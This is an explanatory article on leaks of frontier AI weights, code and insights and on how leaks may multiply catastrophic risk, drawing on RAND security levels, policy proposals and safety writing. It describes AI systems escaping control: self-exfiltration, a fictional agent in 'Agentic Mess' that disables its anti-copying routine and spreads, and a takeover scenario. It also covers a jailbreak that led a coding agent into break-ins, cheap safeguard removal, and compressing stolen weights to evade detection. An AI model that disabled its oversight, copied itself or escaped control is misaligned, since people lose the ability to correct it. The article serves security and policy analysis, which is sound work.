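# Leaks of code and weights from frontier AI projects, and how they multiply catastrophic risk

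## What can leak from an AI project, and who holds it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are examples in late 2026. Each is a set of computer files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. A holder is any group that has a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), whether it trained the model or got the copy from someone else. A leak happens when a model's files, or the code and knowledge behind them, reach people the holder did not authorise. Leaks can be caused by thieves, a badly configured server or an employee with a grudge.

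The companies that build frontier models mostly sell limited access to them. They block some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but they can't do this with a leaked copy. Some researchers conclude that the fewer holders a model has, the better. Others think that good security matters more than the number of holders, or that wide access protects people better than secrecy does. Much of the disagreement depends on what leaks, because a stolen model and a stolen idea are useful in very different ways.

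### Weights, code and insights

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model almost at once, given enough hardware and the software to load them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder than storing it, since the whole terabyte normally has to sit in the memory of a group of specialised chips.

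Hardware also affects how well a stolen model performs. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains on hard reasoning tasks when a model uses more computing power to work out an answer. The same model is therefore more useful to a group with a data centre than to a hobbyist with one server.

Code means the programs that people use to train, run or steer a model. It doesn't include the weights, so it contains no working model. A group with leaked training code still needs data, chips and time, but it can skip much of the trial and error. Code for running a model mainly helps people who already have the weights but can't get them to load properly. Developers also write scaffolds, which are software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to pursue a task. A scaffold lets a chatbot that would otherwise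 answer once and stop run a program, read the error message and try again. People who obtain a leaked scaffold can attach it to whatever model they have, including one they rent.

Algorithmic insight, the knowledge of how to build or improve a model, is the hardest of these to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, points out that insights, unlike weights, generally do not exist as one digital object. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The study lists 44 ways to obtain them, in nine categories. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people and few systems ever have the complete insight.

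An insight can shorten research but is not a working system. How much research it saves depends on who learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. This should make such techniques more attractive to steal, because someone who learns one can try it on an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has deliberately published) and avoid paying for the initial training run.

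### Five events that often go by the same name

People use the word "leak" loosely, and it matters which event they mean, because the developer's options afterwards differ a great deal.

A leak of weights releases the model itself, and nobody can reverse it once the file reaches the public. Every copy is as good as the original, and each downloader can make more. A copy runs on its owner's machines without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot cut off a user by closing an account. A court can order a website to take the file down, but this does not remove the copies already on private drives, and no one can check that a person who promises to delete the file has done so. In principle, the police could contain a theft by a single group by seizing its machines before it passes the file on, but the developer would struggle to be certain that they had done so in time.

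A leak of code is also permanent, but its effects are easier to manage. The developer can change any passwords in the code and rebuild any filter whose workings it exposed, and the code loses value as the project moves on.

Unauthorised use of a model that stays on its owner's servers differs from a leak because the owner can still act. Someone might steal a login or find a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that block harmful use). Such use can still do real damage. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August hackers used the coding agent Cursor against seven companies after convincing it that the break-in was a simulation.

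A government or company can withdraw a hosted model, but not a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. In June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), the US government blocked Claude Fable 5 under an export control, reportedly after Amazon's security team told the White House about a jailbreak. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would then go "back into general release". By September customers could buy its successor, Fable 5.1. Companies also withdraw hosted models for commercial reasons. When Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, it dropped the older Argon from the menu of its Gemini app and announced the end of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*.

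Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies abilities without copying weights, and the copier only needs to be able to send many questions and save the answers. The result is a new model, usually an imperfect imitation, with whatever safeguards its maker chooses to add. A developer that notices the traffic can cut it off, but it cannot take back the answers it has already sent or a model trained on them.

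Deliberately publishing a model's weights has much the same result as a public leak, because the weights cannot be recalled. Amazon, for example, released its own open-weight model in 2026 (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026). Publication differs from a leak in that the holder authorises it, chooses which model to release and when, and can test the model first with publication in mind. A thief takes whatever is most valuable, quite possibly a model that its developer would never have published.

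### Who has the weights in late 2026

Three American companies released new top models within ten days in November 2026. The dates below come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' announcements.

| Developer | Newest models | Other companies that sell access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
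| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (18 November) | None named |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) | Microsoft, for the GPT-6 models of September |

The leading models have similar scores. Neon scores 61 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI. Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max that month, which he ranks behind another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. He adds that no open-weight model of Fable's class has appeared yet.

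TecAdmin lists all the November models, including Alibaba's, as closed, which means that customers can query them over the internet but cannot download the weights. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, and even they do not hold its weights.

The cloud companies are harder to classify. Customers can reach Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but a company can sell access to a model without holding its weights. In June, Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), described two routes to the earlier Fable 5. One was Bedrock, Amazon's own service, which keeps the customer's data inside Amazon's infrastructure. Amazon presumably stores a copy of the weights there, since the service could hardly answer requests without one. The other was a platform that Anthropic operates, with Amazon handling the bill and the login, and Amazon would not need the weights for that. Counting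 Anthropic, between two and four of the companies that sell Fable 5.2 therefore hold its weights, depending on how Google and Microsoft run their services.

A cloud company may store encrypted weights without having the keys, so its staff could not use the copy on its disks. Whether having such a copy counts as holding the weights is partly a matter of taste. For leak risk, it seems safer to count it, since someone has to decrypt the weights to run them, and that happens in the cloud company's building.

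OpenAI's position resembles Anthropic's. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Microsoft was offering these models to its business customers. Google's position is simpler because it trains Gemini and owns the cloud that runs it.

Apple may be an exception to the rule that customers hold nothing. Shivam reports that Apple's future models will build on Gemini under a multiyear agreement with Google, while Apple continues to operate its own devices and servers. If the Gemini-based models run on those servers, Apple holds weights derived from Gemini's, though these could belong to a much smaller model than any in the table.

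It is even harder to tell which governments hold copies of models. An agency that wants to run a model on a network with no outside connection needs its own copy, and it has little reason to disclose that it has one. Companies likewise have little reason to disclose models they have built but not released, so any public list of holders is best treated as a minimum.

The number of organisations that hold a model's weights, the number of copies, and the number of people who could take a copy are often confused, and they can differ widely. Suppose a developer shares a model with one cloud company, and they run it on 400 groups of chips in ten data centres. There are two holders and at least 400 copies, because each group of chips has to load the weights. The number of people who could take a copy might be 30 or 3,000, depending on how the two companies assign permissions. Millions of customers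 can use the model without having access to its weights.

The numbers of holders, copies and people with access each affect the risk of a leak in a different way. A new holder brings its own staff, suppliers and habits, and perhaps the laws of another country. More copies give an intruder more places to look, though 400 copies behind one set of controls may be little worse than 40. When more people have access, an attacker has more people to bribe, threaten or fool.

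Product names are a poor guide to what can leak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which let Anthropic sell it to everyone. According to Mediasat, when Fable blocks a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. So a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would also have the model behind Mythos, the restricted product.

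### The claim in three steps

The worry about leaks and catastrophe comes down to an argument like this:

1. The more holders a frontier model has, the likelier it is that somebody leaks it.
2. A leak removes the limits that the developer had placed on the model.
3. If the new holder then lets the model change itself and act on its own, the possible harm goes up again.

The risk of a leak seems to rise with the number of holders, though one careless holder may add more risk than several careful ones. RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale for roughly this reason.

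Someone who steals a model's weights escapes some of the limits on its use. In September, AWS (2026) explained that Fable 5.1 is one of what Anthropic calls its Covered Models, which carry extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer buys them. Anthropic and its partners can enforce these rules because every request passes through a server that one of them controls, but they can't enforce them on a thief's server. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it is in the weights. But whoever has the weights can try to undo it by training the model further.

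*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, supports this step in general terms. It arranges access to a model along a gradient from tightly restricted to fully open. As access widens, the risks of malicious use, failure to comply with rules, removal of humans from decisions, and discovery of abilities the developers had not foreseen all grow, while the risk of perpetuating bias fluctuates. IST drew these conclusions from working-group meetings, a survey and interviews with experts, and calls them preliminary. They are informed judgements about whether each risk rises or falls, without numerical estimates of how much.

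Agency is a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Mediasat describes an Anthropic engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. This was Anthropic's own demonstration, run on its own supply of chips, and few thieves could afford the chips to repeat it at that scale.

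Self-modification means a system changing its own scaffold, its own weights or the design of its successor. A mild form is already on sale. In June, AWS advertised Fable 5 as "proactively self-updating skills based on learnings", which sounds like a model that revises the instructions it works from without changing its weights. A customer who rents a model can allow this. Retraining the weights requires either a copy of them or a training service that the developer runs and can switch off. A leak of the weights gives outsiders that copy, which is why people who worry about self-modification worry about leaks in particular.

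The claim behind the three steps is that a leak acts as a risk multiplier, meaning it makes other dangers more likely or more severe, even if the leaked model is harmless by itself. Suppose a gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding. If a leaked model raises that to three in a hundred, the leak has tripled an existing risk. But the leak adds nothing if the gang could have legally downloaded an equally good model. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk added beyond what people could already do by other means.

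## The case that every extra holder adds to the danger

People who want as few holders as possible mostly worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats human experts at most mental work. They expect developers to learn how to build AGI before learning how to control it. In that case, somebody will have to hold a working system for a while without fully using it. A leak would give the system to people who may not know or care why its original holder was waiting.

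### Why a careful project needs secrecy

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a blunt early version of the argument in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the document in 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would need, and MIRI published it almost unedited five years later. Two of his six requirements concern leaks. He says a project needs closure, the ability to keep its discoveries to itself in a field that usually publishes them, and operational security, which stops other people from taking them.

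Yudkowsky grades projects on each requirement. Token security keeps strangers from wandering through the building. At the next level, your little brother can't steal the work. At the level he calls adequate, even a major government couldn't steal it quietly without unusual effort. This level requires background checks for all staff, guards in the server room, and servers with no outside connection. He also rules out running the system on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic now sells its best models through that cloud, though Yudkowsky was setting a standard for AGI.

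Yudkowsky is this strict because he expects the first AGI project to spend at least a year with a powerful system that its developers can't yet trust. They need it for one limited task, preventing anyone else from destroying the world with a similar system, and they can't yet trust it even with that. During that year, anyone who has the code could strip out the safety measures and run the system at full power without caring whether they understand what it is doing, which Yudkowsky thinks would kill everyone.

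Caution slows a project down, so a project can be cautious only while it is ahead. Yudkowsky wants a lead of at least a year and preferably two. A leak eliminates that lead, and going slowly then protects nobody, because someone else has the same system and is going faster.

He treats catastrophe as certain if the code reaches the public. He thinks it extremely likely if several governments' spies get the code, since at least one government will get the argument about safety wrong and all of them will fear each other. The danger therefore depends on the least careful holder, and each new holder might be that one. He thinks leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, because they might let someone build an uncontrollable AGI with a tenth of the labour. He also warns that when two projects join up, the combined project has the weaker partner's security. Ofer, a reader of the document, added that researchers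 can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor.

The argument depends on the dangerous year and on the original project being more careful than whoever steals from it. It also predates today's large language models. Yudkowsky wrote about code, but a thief would now want the weights, and running a frontier model at full power takes a data centre. His scenario of several governments with stolen copies is therefore more convincing than his scenario of a public leak, unless the system needs far less hardware than current ones.

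### Many builders, or a few thieves

Secrecy matters less if outsiders can build the same thing themselves. In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), the researcher Asya Bergal described a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if software limits progress more than computing power does, and if individuals get access to much more computing power. She thought it would also be more likely if organisations can't keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or someone threatens their researchers until they talk. At the time, small teams were reproducing big teams' impressive results soon afterwards, with far fewer resources.

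Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the world would probably never reach that point, because a few people would be able to build AGI before many could, and one of them probably would. Things would then get much better or much worse very quickly, and it would hardly matter who could have built the next one. He allowed two exceptions. Powerful hardware might already be plentiful when the secret of how to build AGI gets out. Or governments might successfully ban the research for a while, so that the ability to build AGI spreads while nobody uses it.

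Another participant in the discussion doubted that the first people able to build a dangerous AGI would do so. If laws or fear leave each of them with a 1% chance of going ahead, it takes about 100 of them before one is likely to. Somebody else found 1% hard to believe because he had met two people for whom building AGI was an important goal. One considered it morally good because it would increase the complexity of the universe, and the other was prepared to "walk over bodies". Two people are a small sample, but the exchange shows how much the risk depends on this probability. Keeping the number of capable groups at ten instead of 100 makes a large difference if the probability is 1%, but ten is already far too many if it is 50%.

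So far Kokotajlo's picture fits events better. Six years after Bergal's essay, a few companies lead, and their newest models are closed. Bergal worried that companies would stay open to recruit talent, but the leading American ones mostly haven't.

A group that can't build a frontier system might still steal one. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, warn that incautious groups could get powerful AI by hacking the organisations that develop it. At the time, Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim on AI policy at the research centre GovAI. They expect states to attack AGI developers for military advantage, for profit, or from fear that a rival will get there first. Even a mistaken fear could prompt an attack, since states act on what they believe AI can do.

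They expect the attacks to work because AI projects are so complicated. The paper that introduced GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop and some access to the model. The Linux kernel, one component among many, contains over 20 million lines of code. A browser plug-in can steal source code, and a help-desk employee can reset the wrong person's password. In 2020 hackers who were probably teenagers, with much less patience and money than a government has, fooled a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

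Ladish and Heim want better security at suppliers as well as developers, and they think it would also ease the pressure on developers to race. They do not call for fewer holders, but their account of the problem supports doing so, because every company that handles the weights has its own laptops, suppliers and help desk for attackers to target.

### Drawing from the urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that draws it. People who want fewer AI projects apply this picture to AGI. In their version, each independent project draws a ball, and some balls are AIs that turn against humans. If each draw carries, say, a 5% risk, they argue, humanity should draw as few balls as possible.

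Competition increases the danger because hurried developers cut corners, which makes each project more likely to cause a catastrophe. But even without competition, each additional project would add another chance of catastrophe.

This argument holds only if one dangerous AGI can do more harm than a safe one can repair. Supporters point out that people are easy to kill and can't be brought back, and that someone who credibly threatens a few key people may not have to kill many. A safe AGI might arrive three months before a dangerous one and still be unable to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives more practical reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage. A virus copies itself faster than anyone can develop a cure. Power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws, because the operators can't switch them off for repairs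 or the company that wrote the software has closed.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, describes how governments might gamble repeatedly. A government that fears defeat may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of its AI. If several governments do so, the result is what the paper calls "global Russian roulette". By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

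Critics of the urn argument reply that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. One responsible company could find a reliable method and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone else changes course. Supporters doubt that companies will give valuable methods to their competitors. Some critics think an extra good project currently helps more than an extra bad one hurts, but accept that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that end the world. The disagreement seems to be about whether the damage from a bad project can be repaired. Both sides are guessing, and the answer probably changes as AI improves.

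The urn analogy fits leaks less well than it fits new projects. Someone who steals a model and runs it unchanged has drawn the same ball as the developer. If the original has no hidden tendency to harm people, neither does the copy, though its new owner may intend harm. The thief draws again by retraining the model, building a successor from it, or connecting it to untested software. So for the risk of AI turning against humans, the analogy counts against leaks mainly because of the changes new holders make.

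More projects can make a successful theft more likely, even if each project is harder to break into. In one made-up example, an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, or a 33% chance of breaking into each of three. His chance of getting into at least one of the three is about 70%.

### A leaked system that changes itself

In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), Anthony Aguirre describes what would follow if an AGI escaped by publication, theft, or self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights out. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. He argues that someone would soon remove the AGI's safeguards, because somebody always wants a model to do what it refuses to do. Removing them from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, cost about $200 in server fees. The AGI could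 then earn money, rent computers, copy itself and improve its own design. Aguirre compares it to an invasive species such as the cane toad, except that the AGI could outthink the people trying to get rid of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between one person letting an agent loose and an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human help. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A thief with a handful of servers couldn't run 10,000 copies of a frontier model, so the recursion is mainly a danger from companies and states, whereas a single person could let one agent loose with much less hardware.

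The most detailed account of a small group losing control is fictional. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) describes some open-source developers who write a self-improving agent. The agent is a scaffold that sends prompts to a language model and acts on the replies. It can rewrite the scaffold but not the model's weights, and its goal is to score well on tests such as chess and maths problems. The developers think talk of AI doom is exaggerated, but they add a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself. The agent behaves well in a closed test, so they connect it to other agents and models on the internet.

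The agent treats the routine's error messages as a bug and fixes it with another model's help. By the time a developer switches off the server, copies are running elsewhere. People delete the copies they recognise, but others survive. AI companies turn off access to their big models, and some agents respond by copying medium-sized models to other servers. After blackouts and empty supermarkets, the strongest agent offers to restore order, and grateful humans let it take over most of the world's computers.

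Von Wendt and his co-authors list several assumptions that the story depends on. Open-source agents have to become good and popular before any big company builds AGI, and self-improvement has to go much further than anyone had shown. Kokotajlo objected that the best systems would always be in the big companies and that the open-source models of the time weren't clever enough to start such a process. Von Wendt agreed, and said his group didn't consider the scenario the most likely but had picked it because few people had described it in detail.

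Kokotajlo doubted the story because small groups would have to work with inferior models. Nobody in the story steals a frontier model, but a theft would partly answer his objection. After a leak, small groups might have one of the best models, and no company could turn it off, although they would still have to find the chips to run it.

Hobbyists were trying something similar that spring. They connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to programs that wrote and ran their own code, so the programs could change while GPT-4's weights stayed the same. One program set out to write better plug-ins and began by writing itself a general tool for using the web. Others failed or got stuck in loops. Some observers saw that OpenAI's internal caution gave little protection if it rented the model to customers whose code it never saw. OpenAI could vet those customers and inspect their code, but that would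 help only until people could download an equally good model, which these observers expected within a year or two.

They were about right on the timing. No program built on a model of GPT-4's class has set off anything like the collapse in the story, which suggests that such models were too weak to cause one, but this is little evidence of what a leaked model from 2026 could do.

### Policies, and the copies that already exist

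People who accept the urn argument want fewer projects and slower development. Developers would examine each new system thoroughly, use the safe ones for safety research, and build the next one only when they were confident about it. Strict regulation or a single merged project might achieve this. Either would limit the number of future holders but would not recover a file that has already leaked. Yudkowsky suggests that a project's technical leaders should be ready to erase the disks if their own board decides to publish the AI, but this only works while they know where all the disks are.

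Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single project aimed at world dominance because rivals would sabotage it rather than accept defeat. They propose that the great powers deter one another by threatening such sabotage, while cooperating to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smugglers and help protect the weights of the best models. AI companies would screen for malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences.

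Once a copy of the weights has leaked, it is too late to protect them, and screening doesn't work on a server the thief controls. Chip controls could still help, since a terrorist group can't run stolen weights without chips. They would help most with the largest models, and much less with a model small enough to run on hardware anyone can buy.

MIRI's technical governance team wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the advance of AI. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a computer does. Developers used slightly more than that for near-frontier models in mid-2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would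 need inspectors' approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

For models that already exist, the limit on further training would be 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. According to the notes to the draft, governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, but they can prevent large modifications. The same would presumably be true of leaked weights. But the $200 job that removed Llama 2's safeguards would fall far below the level at which anyone has to report a training run. Sixteen H100s, which need no monitoring, could reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit in about ten weeks, based on the draft's estimate that they take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The treaty also defines training as changing a model's parameters, so an agent that rewrites only its scaffold, like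 the one in *Agentic Mess*, isn't training.

Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed a voluntary halt earlier that year, arguing that armies want the abilities a halt would forbid and that nobody could check who was cheating. Scher and colleagues try to solve the checking problem by tracking chips, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist yet.

They also want to restrict research, which is relevant to Kokotajlo's worry about a temporary ban. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years after a ban, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and people could train it without telling anyone. A halt that covered only big training runs would therefore slowly lead to the world Bergal described.

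Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be far more intrusive. If the model had also leaked, they would have to find the copies before they could control their use.

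## The case that security matters more than the number of holders

Ten well-guarded copies of a model may be safer than one badly guarded copy. People who emphasise security usually accept that each extra holder adds some risk. But they think some holders are so much harder to steal from than others that improving security would do more good than reducing the number of holders. Better security may also be easier to arrange, because a government can make a company improve its security without closing the company or merging it with a rival.

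### One big target or several smaller ones

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson looked at this trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They asked what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects into one, or closed all but the leader. They lean against the idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but they couldn't tell whether it would make theft more or less likely.

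Merging AI projects would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would have more money for security than any of the projects it replaced. It would also probably work closely with the US government, which could protect it the way it protects military secrets.

However, some weak points grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects. In an online discussion of the essay, its authors gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then spent heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 employees. It would have one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people for a spy to bribe.

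They were answering a critic who thought merging a fixed set of resources should reduce the number of targets. For example, engineers would have to check one collection of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. The critic seems right about a merger that changes nothing else, but a government that made the effort to merge its AI companies would probably want the merged project to grow.

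Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single national project to attract more serious attacks, and to attract them earlier, leaving less time to build defences. The critic replied that an early theft does less harm because the stolen model is weaker. Hadshar and Davidson accepted this but weren't confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

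Another reader thought the security of the two arrangements should be compared when their models reach the same ability, rather than on the same date. If a merger speeds up progress, the project has less time to prepare before it reaches that point. If bureaucracy slows the merged project down, security staff have more time. Forethought lists both effects and doesn't know which would be larger.

The authors do think a merger would work better against some thieves than others. Stronger security reduces the number of groups able to steal the weights, probably excluding criminals and small states. China is more skilled than most attackers, and it would have a stronger motive if an American merger threatened to leave it behind. The critic pointed out that making theft harder should discourage China too. The authors agreed, but expected the same increase in difficulty to discourage China less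 than anyone else.

They also see ways to protect several projects at once. The government could provide strong security to all of them, or require it and let the companies work out how to achieve it. The companies might well succeed, given how much money they stand to make. Research could also lower the cost of security.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that several projects are only as safe as the least secure one, and that more projects also mean more people who know something worth leaking.

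The weakest-link argument is most convincing when several holders have the same model. Anthropic's precautions won't protect Fable 5.2 if a thief can copy the same weights from a cloud company with worse security. When each project has its own model, the project that is easiest to rob may not have the best model. But only a few points separated the leading American models in November 2026, so a thief wouldn't lose much by choosing the easiest target.

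The same argument supports a minimum security standard at least as well as it supports a merger. If the weakest project has to match the others' security, most of the problem goes away, although more people would still have access than after a merger.

A merger also might not reduce the number of holders. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project could spread power by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. If those companies received the weights, there could be more holders than there are now with several developers. The project could avoid this by requiring the companies to do the work on its own servers.

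### RAND's five levels

The usual measure for comparing holders' security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because a thief who has them benefits from all the chips, data and research that went into training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

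The researchers identified 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, seducing one, or planting a spy among the job applicants. The most extreme are an armed break-in and a military takeover. For nearly all of them, RAND looked for real attacks that used the same or a similar method. The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is meant to stop the matching class.

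| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| Leading state group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
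| Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 |

A company at SL3 can probably keep out a famous gang of hackers or stop a disgruntled researcher. A company at SL5 has to deal with an opponent that may spend a thousand times as much, knows techniques years ahead of anything public, and has spent decades getting access to other people's networks. This opponent can also intercept communications and protect its agents from prosecution. RAND therefore describes the lower levels as likely to work, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

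These definitions support the case for security. According to RAND, each of the top states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. Suppose five companies hold the same model at SL3. A state could attack all five, but it would probably succeed at the first, so removing the other four would barely reduce its chances of stealing the model. If all five reached SL4, the state would probably need a top-priority operation, and even the strongest states run only a handful of those.

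The number of holders matters more against criminals. SL3 will probably stop a gang, but five companies give the gang five chances.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The levels are therefore better for comparing companies than for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

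Two years later, RAND applied the same scale to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, kept the original 38 methods, and added six that matter more for ideas, for a total of 44. The additions include learning secrets from former employees, getting current employees to reveal them in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

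Weights can stay on a few servers. RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) already bans them from laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. A similar ban on ideas would make research impossible, because researchers need to write ideas down, discuss them and try them out. Researchers have found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, and it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

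The experts were most worried about people. Employees let secrets slip in conference talks and at parties, which firewalls can't prevent. Some methods of attack looked feasible even for amateurs, including using an exposed password or tampering with open-source software that the developer relies on. AI tools add a new problem, because a coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another team that isn't supposed to see them.

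Protection gets more intrusive at each level. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company bans personal devices from AI research and uses software to look for odd behaviour by employees. At ISL4, it adds rooms that block radio signals and requires employees to report relationships and take holidays, since a spy's absence may expose what they were doing. At ISL5, it provides living quarters on site and bans remote work on the protected ideas. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups, which is awkward in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

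The experts disagreed about how much of this was worth doing. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential. But both sides generally accepted that strong security would be expensive and that it was needed against states.

Compartmentalisation, the study's main remedy, resembles the case for fewer holders, because much of security consists of reducing the number of places from which something can leak. But the number of companies is a poor measure of the risk that ideas will leak. One company that tells everything to 2,000 employees may be more likely to leak an idea than three companies that each tell 50.

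A thief who lacks the chips and engineers to apply a stolen idea could still sell it. A thief who has them may gain more from the idea than from a single stolen model, because a good training method can improve every model the thief builds. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas at ISL2 if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

### What file size can do for the defender

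The size of weights also protects them. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in 16 bits, takes up 2.1 terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, which is slower than most home broadband, copying the model out takes about 19 days, and the developer has that long to notice the theft. At the same speed, copying 10 megabytes of source code takes eight seconds.

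A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone who can get into the building with a portable drive. It is also hard to set a low limit for a model that serves customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day. That comes to about three terabytes a day, which is larger than the model in the example. So the developer also has to check that the outgoing data really is text for customers.

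Brown and colleagues studied an attacker who has already broken into the server and has to hide the weights in the service's normal traffic. A company that compresses its model needs the result to run quickly and well, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The researchers report that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the time some thefts take from months to days.

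The 16-fold compression is relative to weights stored at 16 bits, but companies commonly run models they have already compressed by a factor of two or four. In the example above, a thief who found a version compressed by a factor of four would need about five days to steal it without compressing it further. Compressing the original by a factor of 16 cuts that to a little over a day, so the new method makes the theft four times faster rather than 16.

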